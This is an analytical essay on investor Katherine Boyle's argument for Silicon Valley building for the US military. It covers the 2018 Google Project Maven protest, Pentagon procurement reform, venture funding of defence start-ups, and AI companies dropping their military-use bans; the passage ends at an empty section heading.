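# Katherine Boyle's case for Silicon Valley working with the Pentagon and the military

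## Boyle, Google and the 2018 dispute over military work

The American investor Katherine Boyle is a general partner at the Silicon Valley firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and co-founder of its American Dynamism practice, which invests in start-ups that support the national interest. Since 2018 she has argued in essays, speeches and interviews that technologists should build for the US government, especially its military. The industry was split on that question in 2018, when several thousand Google employees asked their company to stop helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage.

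Before she became an investor, Boyle wrote about culture for The Washington Post from 2010 to early 2014. She said in Acquired's *Investing in American Dynamism (with Katherine Boyle)* (2022) that she left because she was convinced the struggling paper would fire her. She then took a business degree at Stanford, spending the summer of 2015 working on defence start-ups at Founders Fund, the investor Peter Thiel's firm. According to the encyclopedia article *Katherine Boyle (venture capitalist)*, she joined the investment firm General Catalyst in 2016, where she pressed for an early stake in the weapons start-up Anduril Industries, and moved to Andreessen Horowitz around the end of 2021.

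Boyle has a financial interest in this argument, because funds she helps run stand to gain if the Pentagon buys more from start-ups. Her official a16z biography, *Katherine Boyle*, lists board or observer seats at five start-ups, including Castelion, which makes hypersonic missiles, and Saronic, which makes autonomous boats. Her financial interest is a good reason to check her factual claims, though it doesn't make her wrong.

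### Investors, primes and the Pentagon

Venture capitalists invest in young companies in return for part-ownership. Most of the companies disappoint, and investors count on a rare success to pay for the rest. In Acquisition Talk's *Katherine Boyle* (2022), a podcast interview about how the Pentagon buys weapons, Boyle said everyone in the business knows that one company will return an entire fund. Start-ups raise money in rounds. Seed investors back a team and a plan, "series A" investors want signs of interest from customers, and "series B" investors want to see customers buying the product in quantity. A start-up that can't show this progress in time runs out of cash.

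The Pentagon is a difficult customer for a company on that schedule. It gives most major weapons contracts to a few prime contractors, or primes. Boyle mentions Lockheed Martin most often. The primes grew by buying other firms after the Cold War, when defence budgets looked likely to shrink, and Boyle estimates that roughly 10,000 companies left the sector in ten years. She says the officials who sign contracts have little reason to try anyone new. Her interviewer, Eric Lofgren, agreed, saying that an official who picks an unknown firm gets plenty of blame if it fails but no reward if it succeeds.

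Some people in the Pentagon had seen the problem. In 2015 defence secretary Ash Carter opened an office, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, to buy commercial technology for the armed forces. Boyle remembers officials visiting Silicon Valley in those years "like a Royal tour" and asking engineers for help. Google was an obvious company to ask because it had some of the best AI researchers in the world.

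### What Google supplied and why its staff objected

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project was meant to use software to find vehicles, people and other objects in the footage, and Google supplied AI for this work. The technology site Gizmodo made Google's role public in March 2018 (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*).

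Google staff wrote a letter to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, which South Asia Citizens Wire's *USA* (2018) reproduces under the date of 4 April. It opens, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The staff asked Pichai to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The policy was a much bigger demand because it would rule out contracts that nobody had yet proposed.

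The reported number of signatures varies by date. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, Shane and Wakabayashi's New York Times report of that week, gave more than 3,100, including dozens of senior engineers. Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* gives nearly 4,000 for the month, and the headline of Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) gives a slightly higher figure. Google's parent company employed about 85,000 people that spring, so roughly one in twenty signed. Far fewer quit, with Gizmodo reporting about a dozen resignations in mid-May and The Next Web later reporting at least 12.

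On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ran out in March 2019. Six days later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who had supported the protest, immediately pointed out this continuing military work in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (Casilli, 2018). Staff had more or less won the cancellation they wanted, but only part of the policy. Accounts in which Google "refused to work with the Pentagon" overstate what the company did.

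The letter's signatories accepted Greene's assurance that Google's technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, but replied that this ruled out very little. Software that spots vehicles from the air works as well for choosing targets as for watching roads, and once Google had delivered it, the Pentagon would decide how to use it. Their moral argument therefore rests on this sentence: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." By this reasoning, a company that knows a likely use of its product and can't prevent it isn't excused because someone else carries it out.

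The signatories also argued that working on one government's drone programme would put users' trust in Google at risk and make it harder for the company to hire. Billions of people in nearly every country trusted Google with their searches, their email and their movements. The signatories had heard the defence that Microsoft and Amazon did such work too, but thought it irrelevant to a company with Google's reach.

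In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want limits on autonomous weapons, published the open letter that Casilli signed, adding a legal objection to Maven. The researchers connected the project to the American practice of targeted killing, including strikes on people whom the military had picked out by their patterns of behaviour without knowing who they were. Lawyers disputed whether such strikes were legal. The researchers argued that better image analysis would contribute to the practice and bring drones a short step closer to killing without human supervision.

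### The reply, and what became of Maven

Greene defended the contract at a company-wide meeting, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Her assurances concerned Google's own product, but other people made a broader case that year and the next. They argued that the military would fly drones and choose targets with or without Google, and would do so with worse tools if the best engineers stayed away. Jeff Bezos, then running Amazon, which was bidding for a very large Pentagon contract, said in October 2018 that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Christopher Kirchhoff, a founding partner of the Defense Innovation Unit, made a similar point in January 2019. In remarks that appear in The Washington Post's *The Technology 202* (2019), he said the Pentagon had once held a monopoly on advanced technology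 and would lose its place at the cutting edge if it ignored what Silicon Valley was developing.

This is a serious reply in the case of drone footage. An analyst who mistakes a family's car for a militant's can get the family killed, and software that labels vehicles more accurately might prevent that. If the strikes will happen anyway, refusing to help could lead to more deaths.

But the reply depends on the military using better software to be more careful. The military might instead strike more often, because a shortage of analysts helps limit how many targets it can find. Outsiders in 2018 had little evidence either way. The reply also leaves out the question of responsibility. Someone can believe that Maven will go ahead regardless and still refuse to build it. That position gets harder to defend as more of the capable people take it, because at some point their refusals leave the military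 with worse tools, which is what worried Bezos and Kirchhoff.

Maven went ahead with other contractors, the most prominent of which was Palantir, a data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded. In May 2024 Palantir won an Army contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of the programme. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, had told Bloomberg in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The signatories had guessed correctly where the technology was heading, though their protest didn't stop it. Google had left Maven almost five years earlier, so the strikes don't show that Greene misled anyone about Google's part. Google has since returned to Pentagon work, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

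### Boyle's argument in 2018 and her bet on Anduril

In the year of the protest, Boyle published an article about start-ups and government in her old newspaper. She later recalled in *Building American Dynamism*, the essay that launched her practice at Andreessen Horowitz, that she had described start-ups as "usurping the responsibilities of governments at breathtaking pace" (Boyle, 2022). Her examples were Uber and Lyft, which had taken over some of the work of public transport, and Palantir, which was assisting the intelligence agencies. In describing the article to Acquired, she added SpaceX's work for NASA and said that the companies preferred not to talk about this side of their business.

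Boyle was describing a trend that, she told Acquired, was already under way whether people judged it good or bad. That would not have been much help to someone deciding whether to sign the Google letter, because the signatories knew that technology companies did government work. They were asking whether Google should do this particular kind. Uber is also a weak precedent for Maven, because leaving some of a city's transport to a private company may make its buses better or worse but doesn't raise the question of who is a lawful target.

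The argument shaped her next work as an investor. In 2021 General Catalyst gave her a practice devoted to start-ups that, according to Fortune (2021), fill gaps left by the authorities.

Boyle made her main bet, on Anduril, before the article appeared, persuading General Catalyst to put $2 million into the company's seed round. Anduril's founders, including Palmer Luckey, the inventor of the Oculus virtual-reality headset, and Trae Stephens of Founders Fund, started the company in 2017. It was best known early on for surveillance technology that used cameras and AI to track people near the Mexican border.

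Her stated reasons for this are mostly about business. On a podcast quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The investment thesis behind Anduril* (2021), she said that the Pentagon did not know how to buy commercial products off the shelf, and that in 70 years nobody in the sector had built a contractor as large as Anduril wanted to become. The founding team had experience at Palantir and Oculus and a plausible plan. If they could change what the Pentagon bought and how, the company would be enormous. She thought this would be very hard to do, which is part of the attraction for a venture investor.

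To support the $2 million investment, Boyle wrote a 16-page memo on just war theory, the largely Christian tradition that sets conditions for going to war and for how force may be used in it. *Katherine Boyle (venture capitalist)* cites Julia Black's October 2025 profile of Boyle in The New York Times for this. The memo suggests that she took the ethical question seriously at a time when, as she recalls, defence was deeply unpopular in San Francisco. In 2022, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the news, she told Acquired that Anduril had been one of the clearest investments she ever made, because she was sure people would change their minds about it.

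Pentagon officials liked "dual-use" companies, which sell the same technology to businesses and to the military. Boyle disagreed, telling a Defense News round table that a young company "can't have two missions", as Aitoro (2020) reported in *Silicon Valley investors to DoD*. She meant that ten people can't pursue two kinds of customer at once, but a company with one mission also avoids the dispute that Google had. People who joined Google to work on search or maps found out later that their employer was analysing drone footage, while anyone who applies to Anduril knows what it sells.

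### What Boyle has said about Maven

Boyle has said little about Maven directly, and her clearest remarks came years afterwards. In January 2019 the Washington Post's newsletter contrasted her and other investors with the employees protesting at large technology companies, but it quoted her only on the market. She said defence was moving from hardware and battleships to software, and the next big contractor might come from Silicon Valley. In the 2022 Acquired interview, one of the hosts brought up JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and Boyle called it a good example of Google pulling out because some employees did not want to work with the military. Google did drop out of that competition in October 2018, but the reasons it gave, which Boyle did not mention, were that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles and that it lacked some of the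 government certifications the contract required.

Her fullest statement is from an interview that a16z (2026) posted on 17 February 2026. In the transcript, The a16z Show's *WSJ x a16z* (2026), she says her firm marks 2017 as the turning point, when Google refused to work with the Pentagon and there was "a walkout of employees saying we will not work with the US Government". She says patriotic engineers then decided they did want such work, "and that's when Anduril was founded".

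Boyle's account gets several details wrong. Maven began in 2017, but the letter, the resignations and Google's decision all came in 2018. The Maven protest consisted of a petition and about a dozen resignations. Google employees staged a mass walkout in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and she may be confusing the two protests. The petition's signatories objected to warfare technology, which is narrower than refusing to work with the government.

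Anduril can't have been a response to the Google protest, because it already existed when the staff wrote their letter, and Boyle had argued for investing in it the year before. The dispute may well have helped Anduril recruit, or persuaded other founders to follow it, and Boyle's looser claim that a number of defence companies appeared afterwards could still be right.

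## The warning to the Pentagon and the American Dynamism essay, 2021 and 2022

Boyle made her general case for companies like Anduril in *Building American Dynamism*, which Andreessen Horowitz published on 14 January 2022, soon after she joined. She begins with *The Decadent Society*, a 2020 book by the columnist Ross Douthat, who thought America had failing institutions, a stagnant economy, falling birth rates and a derivative culture. She agrees with him about the institutions. Her main example is the withdrawal from Afghanistan after $2 trillion of spending, which she thinks damaged the military, until then the part of government Americans trusted most. Schools and the medical establishment had also lost trust during the pandemic.

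She thinks Douthat was wrong to include technology in the decline. By 2022 the six most valuable American companies were all technology companies, whereas in 1996 none of the top six had been. During the pandemic people relied on Moderna's vaccine, Amazon's deliveries and Zoom while public institutions struggled. She concludes that "the only way to reverse the course of stagnation" is for technologists to build companies that support the national interest, in housing and education as well as defence.

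Her evidence doesn't support the word "only". A company's market value reflects what investors expect it to earn, and a company can earn a lot without being good at running schools or winning wars. Moderna is also an odd example, since it developed its vaccine with government scientists and federal money. The examples support a weaker claim, that government works better when it can call on capable private companies. That may be enough for her argument, because she was asking founders and officials to work together.

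Boyle gives three reasons for building now. First, venture investing has grown from a niche into a global industry, and she thinks investors take risks and monitor results better than officials do. Second, talented young people who would once have gone into public service now join start-ups. Third, the customer is changing, "albeit reluctantly", as officials who use good software at home grow tired of 20-year-old software at work.

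To show that investors allocate money better, Boyle says that over two decades about $1 trillion went into American venture-backed companies, while $6 trillion went to the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan. She attributes the different results to "incentives, not investment". Even if both totals are right, they can't show that investors allocate money better, because venture investors choose which problems to take on and can avoid those that look hopeless or unprofitable. One big winner can also make a fund a success, but a war can't be judged by that standard.

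A fairer test would compare public and private efforts at the same task. Rocket launches come close to such a test, and her case is much stronger there, since private companies have cut the cost of reaching orbit. But NASA was one of SpaceX's customers, so public money helped pay for that success.

### Why two years

Boyle's claim that the Pentagon was changing as a customer seems hard to reconcile with what she had told it six weeks earlier. On 2 December 2021, the day before Pentagon leaders and defence executives met at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, she addressed a series of tweets to them. She said the Pentagon had "at most, two years before founders walk away and private capital dries up", as Breaking Defense's *Silicon Valley warns the Pentagon* (2021) reported. Thousands of start-ups had received money from the Pentagon's innovation offices, and many thought they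 had won real contracts. Boyle disagreed because the awards rarely led to orders for a finished product.

The two-year figure came from how start-ups raise money. Boyle told Acquisition Talk in January 2022 that companies run on cycles of 18 to 24 months. Anduril's Trae Stephens told Breaking Defense that more than three years can pass between a programme's appearance in a draft Pentagon budget and a contract. So even if a start-up with enough money for 24 months finds an interested officer on its first day, it can run out of cash at least a year before the order arrives.

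A defence company can raise more money before it wins a production contract, but only from investors who believe the contract is coming. Boyle said small research awards were often enough to persuade series A investors, but series B investors required a production contract. She saw defence companies dying at this stage, when they were perhaps two to four years old. People in the industry call the gap between a successful prototype and a production contract the valley of death. Stephens said it had never been easier to get research and prototype money or harder to get production contracts.

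Boyle expected companies to run out of cash, after which investors would avoid what she called "a dead category". She wasn't predicting that investors would lose patience on a particular date.

### Picking winners

At the forum, defence secretary Lloyd Austin promised to expand a research programme that had already given contracts to more than 2,500 small businesses that year. Boyle thought 2,500 was too many. She told Acquisition Talk that investors would be lucky to find 50 good companies in the field, and compared the Pentagon to a novice investor who puts a little money into everything.

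Boyle gave the example of a $100 million budget. Divided among 1,000 companies, it would give each $100,000, which might employ one engineer for part of a year. She wanted the Pentagon to instead award five production contracts of $20 million each to companies that had already done well in trials. Private investors would take the contracts as proof that the Pentagon wanted the products, and would add money. Five or ten such companies would be enough to keep Silicon Valley interested, she said, provided they weren't all like SpaceX and Palantir, whose billionaire founders could afford to wait.

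She also thought competition with China left the United States little choice. China picks its best companies and forces them to work with the state. The United States can't force its own companies to do so, so it has to pay them.

The comparison with venture capital is weak because the Pentagon owns no stake in the companies it picks, so one company's success wouldn't cover the losses on the others. If four of its five choices fail, it has only one useful product, which gives it more reason than an investor to back many companies early on. Boyle's advice makes more sense once trials have shown which products work.

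Even then, a contract on this scale might not get a company across the valley. Acquisition Talk's *Time is running out for DoD with Silicon Valley* (2021) found the same problem with two $50 million awards from a proposed $100 million innovation fund. Each company would have to live on its award for two or three years until the Pentagon set up a programme. The company would then have to compete with companies such as Lockheed Martin and wait about two more years.

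### From changing the culture to changing the law

In her 2021 thread, Boyle wrote that "DOD doesn't need acquisition reform or to burn down the house". She thought the law already allowed what she wanted, but that procurement officers had no incentive to try it. She made the same argument later in 2022 in *Interview: Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist*, an email exchange with the economics blogger Noah Smith, pointing out that the Pentagon already had to give preference to commercial technology.

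Boyle's emphasis on culture had good support. Acquisition Talk explained that officials could sometimes place a production order directly with a company that had completed a research award or won a prototype competition. Most contracting offices wouldn't take the risk. But culture can't explain the whole delay, because even a bold official can't spend money that Congress hasn't provided. When Lofgren asked Boyle about the three to five years it takes to get money through the Pentagon's budget and Congress, she returned to culture and incentives.

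By 2025 she was campaigning to change the law. On 15 September Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025), in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform*, called the procurement system "Soviet-style" and quoted with approval a congressman's call to blow it up instead of tweaking it. Their initiative sought five changes in that year's defence bill:

- a requirement to look for commercial products first
- more freedom to move money between programmes
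- less weight on a company's past contracts
- lighter rules for a wider group of newcomers
- better incentives for procurement staff

Two weeks later she and Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator, argued for the bill in *US could lose next major war due to Pentagon’s ‘broken’ acquisition system* (Sheehy and Boyle, 2025). They were surprisingly gentle with the prime contractors, which they said "are what the Pentagon has made them".

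Boyle hadn't completely reversed herself, since a law can change incentives and one of the five reforms was meant to do that. The demand for commercial products first is harder to reconcile with her earlier view. She said in 2022 that officials already had to prefer commercial technology but often didn't buy it. She would need to explain why a stronger rule would work better when officials still get no reward for taking risks.

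Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced similar changes on 7 November 2025. Officials would be able to buy a commercial product that met 85% of their requirements, and to move money away from a disappointing one within 60 days. According to TBPN Digest, which summarises interviews from a technology talk show, Boyle considered this the most substantial reform order in a decade. Pentagon leaders had long promised such reform. The transcript in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College* shows that Hegseth opened with a passage he then revealed was almost word for word from a speech Donald Rumsfeld gave on 10 September 2001.

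### How the forecast turned out

A few weeks before the two years in her warning ended in December 2023, Boyle (2023) said in *How to Win the Fight for America* that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the prediction "a moot point" only months after she made it. She hadn't treated it as moot at the time. After the invasion, she told Smith that private capital and the best software engineers would go elsewhere unless start-ups won real production contracts within 18 months. Silicon Valley Defense Group's *From Ukraine to RNDF* (2022) still repeated her original warning in December 2022 and urged the Pentagon to pick winners.

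Boyle forecast that founders and investors would leave if they didn't get production contracts. She was right about the Pentagon's slowness, and the contracts mostly didn't come in time. Contrary Research's *Modernizing the Defense Department* puts venture-backed companies' share of the Pentagon's $411 billion in contracts in 2023 at under 1%, compared with 0.5% in 2010. But she was wrong about investors, who stayed and put record sums into defence start-ups in 2025. The war probably explains much of why they stayed. It didn't remove the delays in the Pentagon's budget, but it made investors willing to keep companies going for longer without a large order, which her reasoning about 24-month cycles hadn't allowed for.

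Some large orders have come since. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that Anduril had a ten-year military contract for more than $20 billion in products and services. Anduril isn't quite the proof Boyle asked for, because Palmer Luckey was already rich from selling Oculus when he helped found it. In 2026 the Pentagon also announced its first production agreement for a low-cost hypersonic missile and plans to buy thousands of other cheap munitions. *Defense Tech's Big Test* (2026), a CNAS essay by the venture investor Mela Louise Norman, says venture-backed companies helped develop some of these weapons but doesn't name the companies. Mach Industries has won a contract for a large drone to fly from aircraft carriers, but the drone is new, so the contract looks closer to development than to production.

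Start-ups still receive a tiny share of Pentagon spending. The latest figure, from Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026), is that 100 leading start-ups received 0.5% of the money the Pentagon committed to contracts in 2025. In December 2025, Jeans, Stone and Brock of Reuters reported a higher share, 1.3% for the first three quarters of the year, up from 0.6% a year earlier. They measured it against a smaller total, which included only contracts with defence firms.

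The same 100 companies received $4.3 billion in fiscal 2025. That would be almost 1% of Pentagon contracts, but Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026) describes it as spending by the whole federal government. By comparison, the five largest prime contractors receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

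In *A Tale of Two Markets*, FitzGerald (October 2026) wrote that production contracts "remain as elusive as ever". He cited government auditors who had reviewed 450 prototype awards that the Defense Innovation Unit made from 2016 to 2023. Only 14% of the awards, or about 63, had led to production. The rate among completed prototypes was 51%, which suggests that much of the trouble comes before a prototype is finished.

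Boyle's $20 million now looks too small as well. An executive at the aircraft start-up Hermeus told Jeans and colleagues that a prototype contract might be worth $10 million to $30 million, so some companies already receive the sum in her example while they wait for a major production order. Norman says a hardware company may need to raise $100 million or more in a single round to pay for factories and staff. A $20 million order in 2022 might have encouraged investors, but it wouldn't have paid for a factory on that scale.

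### New monopolies and the role of the state

Margaret Mullins, who advised the deputy defence secretary in the Biden administration, criticised Boyle and other defence investors and founders in *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (Foreign Affairs, 8 January 2026). Mullins (2026) agrees that the Pentagon buys too slowly, but thinks the investors' reforms could help large technology firms get established and then buy up smaller rivals. Anduril has acquired nine companies since 2017, and Palantir seven since 2013. Both companies say they need to expand what they can offer, which is how the older contractors justified their own mergers.

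Boyle told Acquisition Talk that concentration is "actually a good thing" in her world, because the best companies grow. She faults the primes for buying small firms for their contracts and neglecting research. That is a real difference, but once only one company can supply a weapon, the Pentagon is in a weak position to bargain over its price, however that company became the only supplier.

In May 2025 Boyle welcomed an Army plan to reopen programmes to competition every year or two, according to TBPN Digest's *Katherine Boyle on the Army's transformation initiative* (2025). Regular competition would protect the Army from a complacent winner, but it would also make orders less dependable, and investors want dependable orders before they pay for a factory. In a CNAS publication, Norman argues that Congress should instead allow more multi-year purchases. Anduril's ten-year contract is closer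 to what Norman wants.

Mullins also disputes Boyle's history. Boyle traces the industry's decline to the mergers of the mid-1990s, but Mullins cites a 1989 study that found the number of suppliers in parts of the industry fell by 67% between 1982 and 1987. She credits GPS, the internet and semiconductors to government money and direction combined with industry's expertise. The Pentagon then lost much of its ability to manage such work, as its procurement workforce shrank by half between 1989 and 1999. During the same decade Congress cut military-specific rules and made commercial technology the default choice, which is close to what Boyle's campaign asked for in 2025. Mullins's objection to deregulation therefore applies better to Boyle's later position than to her 2021 position, when she thought the rules were fine.

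Boyle accepts that the government once built great things, and her essay mentions the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing. She told Acquisition Talk that America lost its culture of service when it ended the draft in 1973. She doubted the country could get it back, so she thought the Pentagon would have to go where the talented engineers were. The end of the draft is a doubtful explanation, because the draft supplied soldiers, and the government could hire civilian engineers with or without it.

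Mullins wants the Pentagon to rebuild its expertise by hiring more procurement officers, engineers and technologists. Boyle's plan needs some of these people too, because choosing five good companies out of 2,500 is difficult. An official who can't judge the technology may choose the company with the best-known investors.

### Boyle's financial interest

Andreessen Horowitz is one of those well-known investors. It backs 15 of the 100 start-ups on the 2026 list, according to Axios. Boyle reasons that a production contract attracts more private money. If so, her firm's holdings can rise in value as soon as the Pentagon picks one of its companies, long before anyone knows whether the company can deliver in quantity.

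Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, joined the Defense Policy Board in June 2026. The board advises the defence secretary and doesn't award contracts, but its advice can affect what the military decides it needs. Andreessen's firm partly owns some of the companies that might supply those needs.

Smith asked Boyle in 2022 whether venture capitalists should lobby Congress over procurement. She replied that lobbying meant "pushing for a change in policy" and said, "We aren't doing that." She said they wanted to teach officials how start-ups grow. By her definition, her 2025 campaign to change the defence bill was lobbying, though not improper.

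Boyle had answered the broader charge of self-interest in her 2022 interview with Acquisition Talk, well before Andreessen's appointment. When Lofgren asked why the public should care whether Silicon Valley firms succeed, she said the question was "whether the country succeeds or fails", because America's rivals were using their most talented engineers and the Pentagon wasn't.

Officials without her financial interest agreed with much of Boyle's diagnosis. At the 2021 forum the Air Force chief of staff, General CQ Brown, said venture capital would "walk" if the Pentagon didn't act quickly, and Austin called the barriers to newcomers "far too steep", according to Breaking Defense. Their agreement gives reason to believe her about the problem, but not about which companies should win. Boyle has supported choosing companies through open trials, in which the Pentagon describes a problem and sees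 who can solve it. Such trials would also let officials judge her firm's companies without relying on her word.

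## Ukraine and the claim that the industry's culture changed, 2022 to 2026

Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after Boyle published her American Dynamism essay, and she has since described the invasion as the event that changed Silicon Valley's attitude to the military. She told a Fortune conference in October 2024 that the war "changed everything about how young people think" about the Pentagon's work, according to a recording on Dailymotion. She said people had laughed at her when she looked for defence founders between 2016 and 2018.

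That is hard to reconcile with what she said before the invasion. In January 2022 she said many young engineers already wanted defence work, and her essay that month relied on talented young people joining start-ups. If she was right, the war may have added to their number or made investors notice them, but it wasn't what first attracted them to the work.

Boyle has also named Covid as a cause, and at the Fortune conference she put it first. American hospitals ran short of protective equipment in 2020, and Marc Andreessen responded with an angry essay, *It's Time to Build*. Boyle thinks the episode made founders ask what they could do in the physical world after years of working on phone apps.

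These accounts can fit together if the change came in stages. In this version, a few founders, including Anduril's, started early, the pandemic interested more founders in manufacturing, and the war then made weapons work respectable. This history is plausible but difficult to test, because almost any sign of interest in defence since 2017 would fit it. Boyle's evidence also comes mostly from the founders she meets, and engineers who dislike weapons work have little reason to pitch to her.

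In 2025 Boyle tried to explain why the industry had drifted away from defence. On a podcast with Ulevitch and other colleagues, *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*, she recalled moving from Washington in 2014. She said Washington commuters see people in uniform every day because the metro stops at the Pentagon, while someone could spend a decade in Silicon Valley without seeing any. She also blamed *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about Facebook's founding, which she thinks taught a generation of students that technology meant software.

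This might explain why many engineers never considered defence, but not why the Google staff who had considered it objected. Andreessen came closer to their reasons on the same podcast when he mentioned Vietnam and the question of whether anyone could trust "the system that took us into Iraq". He doesn't share that outlook, but he called the differences serious and legitimate.

Boyle often says she invests in people who don't remember 11 September 2001. Founders that young don't remember the arguments over invading Iraq either. Some of the change she noticed may therefore have come from a new generation entering the industry rather than older people changing their minds.

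### The 2023 speech

Boyle turned this history into a moral argument in *How to Win the Fight for America*, a speech she gave to a defence investment conference in Washington in November 2023. The Free Press published the text. She asked how an enemy could beat the United States "without firing a single shot", and most of her answers concerned morale. She said Americans would lose if they grew afraid of technology, treated people who build things with suspicion, or stopped believing in good and evil. If the country lost, she said, it would be "because we doubt our inheritance", not because it lacked the know-how to make missiles and drone swarms.

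Boyle treats building for defence as a statement of belief as well as a business. She said she asks young founders, "What is your creed?", and what they would declare publicly even if people maligned them for it.

Boyle has a point that willingness matters. The United States relies on engineers choosing this work, so their opinion of the country affects what its forces can buy. But she underrated manufacturing knowledge, which confidence alone wouldn't have supplied. When the Fortune interviewer asked her a year later what kept her up at night, she talked about the decline of the defence industrial base and credited engineers trained at SpaceX with the knowledge that would save it.

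One of her statistics was also wrong. She said a Wall Street Journal poll had found that under 30% of Americans thought patriotism important, down from 70%. The Journal's figure was 38%, and it counted only people who called patriotism "very important".

A more serious objection is that Boyle treats disagreement about particular wars and contracts as a loss of faith in America. She gave the speech five weeks after Hamas's attack on Israel, and in it she criticised people who let "nuance" get in the way of condemning the murder of children. But deciding whether an American company should supply a particular army in a particular campaign requires much more nuance than condemning a massacre, and people who love their country can reach different answers.

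Ben Horowitz recalled on the podcast with Ulevitch and colleagues that Sundar Pichai had described the Google protest to him as a revolt by "the international AI community". A foreign researcher who refuses to work on American drones isn't failing in a duty to America. The protesters also did rather well by Boyle's test, since they publicly stated their beliefs and about a dozen gave up their jobs.

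Boyle didn't mention those employees in the speech or say that turning down a contract is unpatriotic. But she didn't allow that a patriot might think a particular war is wrong.

Tianyu Fang, who studies the history of technology at Harvard, instead criticizes the industry as a whole. In *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, Fang writes that its patriotism may be sincere but is "nonetheless self-serving", because an arms race with China justifies whatever technology companies want to build. Fang adds that companies promising to defend liberal values abroad have sold surveillance tools at home, and gives Palantir's work on deportations as an example. Someone could object to such a contract because they accept Boyle's creed.

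### Where the money went

Boyle told the Fortune audience that there had been "a sea change" in Silicon Valley. The strongest evidence for her claim is the growth in investment. Fang cites Crunchbase data showing that venture investment in American defence start-ups grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, to around $3 billion. PitchBook estimated that deals reached a record in 2025, with valuations double those of the year before. Boyle's own practice had become a dedicated $600 million fund by March 2025, according to *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2025).

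A comparison of 2019 with 2024 can't show what caused the growth, because the pandemic and the invasion both fell between those years. It also doesn't show a broad movement. Anduril, the boat-maker Saronic and the drone company Shield AI together raised about $3.3 billion in three later rounds, more than the whole field had raised in 2024. A few investors making very large investments could produce that total even if most engineers hadn't changed their minds.

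Investors also had commercial reasons for backing defence companies, which had little to do with patriotism. Fang points out that online marketplaces, social media and delivery apps had become crowded, and quotes Peter Thiel saying in 2018 that the big ideas in consumer internet might already have been tried. Meanwhile, defence budgets were growing. In August 2024, Y Combinator, the start-up programme that helped launch Airbnb and DoorDash, backed its first weapons company, whose founder's online profile read "Missiles are cool."

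### Companies drop their restrictions

Company rules changed later than Boyle's story about Ukraine suggests. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in early 2024, almost two years after the invasion, and won a $200 million Pentagon contract in June 2025. Meta prohibited military use of its Llama models until November 2024, when it made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Google deleted its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

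Fang reports that Google explained its decision by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead it. This reasoning is closer to Boyle's argument about China than to her account of Ukraine. The timing also fits two other explanations. AI had become far more useful to armed forces by 2024, and Donald Trump had returned to office shortly before Google acted.

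Anthropic, a rival to OpenAI founded by its former employees, announced in June 2025 a version of its Claude model for defence and intelligence agencies. By early 2026 Claude was one of the few AI models available for classified work, according to Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.

On this measure Boyle was right that the industry had changed. In 2018 Google promised not to make weapons. By 2025 it had dropped that promise, and none of these four companies refused to work with the military. But executives write these policies, and their staff may not agree.

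### What the staff thought

The best-known survey of staff opinion suggests that Silicon Valley was less hostile to begin with than Boyle remembers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 American AI professionals in 2019 and published the results in November 2020. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and they were more willing when the project had a humanitarian purpose.

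The sample was small, and those who answered may have differed from those who didn't. Still, the survey came only a year after the Google protest and well before the 2022 invasion. Roughly one in twenty Google employees signed the Maven letter, and their protest may have led investors, including Boyle, to overestimate how much the rest objected. If most engineers never minded military work, the industry's culture had less room to change. To measure the war's effect, researchers would need to ask similar people the same questions after the invasion.

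Protests haven't disappeared. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud-computing contract with Israel. In May nearly 200 people at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. Time magazine, which reported the letter in August, put them at about 5% of the laboratory's staff. That is close to the share of Google's workforce that signed the 2018 letter.

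The companies' response to protests has changed more than the share of staff who object. Google gave up Maven after a petition, but it kept Nimbus and dismissed people who had occupied its offices. The dismissals gave other employees a new reason to keep quiet, so a fall in protests after 2024 wouldn't necessarily mean that more of them approved of the work.

Andreessen believes the objections were always shallow. On the podcast with Ulevitch and colleagues, he said that in about 2017 the staff of a technology company were furious that it sold services to the immigration enforcement agency. The chief executive invited a former Obama administration official to explain border security to them, and three people came. "I think it's just over now," Andreessen said of that level of emotion. The rest of the staff may have stayed away because they didn't care about the facts, or because they doubted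 that a speaker their boss had chosen would change anything.

### Anthropic's two conditions

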